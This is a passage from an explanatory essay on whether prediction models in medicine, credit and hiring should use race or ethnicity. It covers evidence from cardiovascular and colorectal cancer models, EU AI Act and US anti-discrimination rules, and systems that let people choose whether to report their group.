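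The index is meant to measure one of the things that race may stand for. But it describes a neighbourhood, so a well-paid person in a poor area gets the same value as an unemployed neighbour. It also doesn't measure discrimination that a person faces elsewhere.

In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility With the AHA PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations*, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024) calculated that switching to the PREVENT equations would move 53% of US adults aged 30 to 79 to a lower risk category and 0.4% to a higher one. If treatment thresholds stayed the same, 14.3 million fewer people would take or qualify for statins, and 2.6 million fewer would take or qualify for blood pressure drugs. The researchers estimated that this could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. The change would affect a larger share of Black adults than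 of White adults.

These figures do not isolate the effect of removing race, because PREVENT also uses newer data and different inputs, and the old equations tended to overestimate risk. The number of people treated also depends on the risk threshold, which the 2025 US blood pressure guideline lowered from 10% over ten years to 7.5% when it adopted PREVENT.

### Race as a predictor or as a stand-in

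A study of colorectal cancer provides better evidence for using race. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence When Race and Ethnicity Are Omitted as Predictors* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compared models with and without race that predicted whose cancer would return after surgery. It used data from 4,230 patients in southern California. The table gives the share of recurrences that each model missed.

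| Model | Hispanic patients | White patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without race and ethnicity | 12.0% | 3.1% | 8.9 points |
| With race and ethnicity | 9.2% | 7.9% | 1.3 points |

Including race also improved calibration across groups. Most of the narrowing in the table comes from the higher rate for White patients, so the result is less favourable than it first appears. White patients may have had fewer false alarms in exchange, so this is not necessarily levelling down. The improvement for Hispanic patients is small compared with its margin of error. Separate models for each group did not help further, probably because the groups were too small.

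*Using measures of race to make clinical predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2023) defends the use of race on more general grounds. Suppose a treatment does more good than harm for patients whose risk is above 10%, and two equally large groups have the same test results but risks of 4% and 14%. A doctor who does not know a patient's group estimates everyone's risk at 9% and treats nobody, so the second group misses a treatment that would help it. If the risks are 8% and 14%, the doctor estimates 11% and treats everybody, including the first group, for whom the treatment does more harm than good. A doctor who knows each patient's group makes the right choice for both groups in both cases.

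The argument is valid, and it explains why ignoring useful information is not automatically fair. But it assumes that the estimated risks are correct, that there is enough treatment for everyone who would benefit, and that using race does no harm of its own. Estimates from small samples may be wrong, and there are not enough donated kidneys for everyone who would benefit from one.

Critics doubt the third. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that race in a medical model can act as a "smoke screen" that attributes differences in health to something nobody can change, and so excuses inaction on their causes. A direct measurement is also more useful to the patient than race. If a model finds that missed follow-up appointments raise the risk of recurrence, a hospital can offer transport, but it cannot change a patient's ethnicity. However, Manski and colleagues extended their analysis to include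 programmes that prevent disease by tackling its social causes, and reached a similar conclusion in favour of using race.

The two positions overlap, since both allow a developer to add the suspected cause to the model and check whether race still improves predictions for each group. When cystatin C is added, race no longer does, so it can be removed. Khor and colleagues' results do not show what ethnicity stood for, and until that is known, removing it could leave more recurrences among Hispanic patients undetected. Suriyakumar and colleagues would include race only where there is evidence of a gain, which seems the right rule, provided that developers keep looking for the cause of the gain.

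### European law

The EU's AI Act regulates the data behind "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, assess people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the official text as amended in July 2026, contains three requirements that bear on unequal performance:

- The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used.
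- The data must reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the system's purpose requires. A model for Indianapolis cannot simply rely on records from Boston.
- Developers must examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.

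The article sets no maximum gap between groups and no minimum sample size.

Checking for bias by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the AI Act's original exception to this ban, which covered only providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and the makers and users of other AI.

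An organisation may process the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must limit access to the data, must not pass the data to others, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The EU's data protection authorities asked for the strict-necessity test in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

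Article 4a covers finding and correcting bias, but it does not appear to cover a finished model that needs each person's ethnicity for every prediction, because the data would have to remain in use. A hospital using such a model would need another legal basis, such as the patient's explicit consent. Sex and age are not in the specially protected category, so developers can test for gaps between women and men without relying on Article 4a.

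Article 4a already applies, but the duties in Article 10 do not start until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

### American law

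US law restricts group-aware models more directly in credit and employment. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in a credit decision, with few exceptions. A lender may not use a separate model for Black applicants even if it would predict their repayments better. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, but not to the disadvantage of applicants aged 62 or over. The regulation generally stops lenders from asking about race, except for purposes such as monitoring mortgage lending, so many lenders cannot easily test whether their models perform worse for some racial groups.

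Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to treat applicants differently by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A 1991 amendment bans adjusting test scores or using different cut-off scores on these grounds. The amendment rules out most of the group-specific models and thresholds described earlier, even if they would be more accurate.

A group-blind model can break the law too. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employment test that excludes one group more than another is illegal unless the employer can show it is job-related and necessary for the business. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing this doctrine (Executive Order 14281). In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from Regulation B, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that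 receive federal money.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so Title VII still contains the doctrine and workers can still sue. But federal agencies now put less pressure on developers to look for unequal results, while the limits on using group membership to correct those results remain. The doctrine also does little about unequal accuracy, because it concerns selection rates.

In health care, the law allows race as an input but requires some scrutiny. A 2024 rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. From May 2025 it required them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. A search for such inputs would have found the old kidney equation, but not the race-blind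 health programme algorithm that used cost to measure need. The rule's general ban on discrimination through decision tools still covers algorithms like the second one, but someone has to detect the discrimination in another way.

### Letting people choose

A developer can let each person choose whether to report their group. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* sets two conditions for such a system. People who report their group should get more accurate predictions, on average, than they would have without reporting it, and people who decline should get predictions at least as accurate as those of a model trained without group data.

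The second condition rules out the common shortcut of guessing the missing answer. In one dataset of heart patients, a wrong guess could raise a group's error by 4.6 percentage points, so people who wanted to keep their information private could have received worse predictions.

Before asking a question, the system shows the expected gain from answering it. In the paper's example, a model predicts deaths in intensive care from medical data and, optionally, HIV status and age. The system tells patients over 30 who have reported having HIV that also giving their age should reduce the error by 21.5 points. It does not ask younger patients with HIV for their age, because answering would bring no gain. Asking one question at a time matters because patients might otherwise misjudge the gain from giving their age. If the system listed only the gains for reporting HIV status alone (3.7 points) and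 for reporting both (16.7), they might subtract and conclude that age would add 13 points.

The systems requested less information than ordinary models on all six medical datasets. But the gains promised for reporting are estimates, and on one dataset a group still did significantly worse after reporting, although the system was designed to prevent this. The experiments also assumed that people would report whenever they could expect any benefit, and did not test how real patients understand the offer.

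To make an informed choice about disclosing their group, people need to know the expected gain, how uncertain it is, and that it is an average for their group that may not apply to them individually. They should also know what prediction they will get if they decline, who will see their answer, how long the organisation will keep it, and whether it will serve any other purpose. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend collecting race to measure a model's performance even when the model does not use it, and telling people so. A patient may be happy to help with testing but not want race to affect a diagnosis, so a form should ask permission for each use separately.

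Asking for consent has problems even when people are well informed. If many members of a group decline, the developer has too little data to measure the model's errors for them, and those who answer may differ from those who do not. A job applicant may also feel unable to refuse an employer's question. People do not always want an accurate prediction, either. Someone hoping for a transplant may prefer a score that exaggerates their illness, and so have a reason to report whichever group produces that score.
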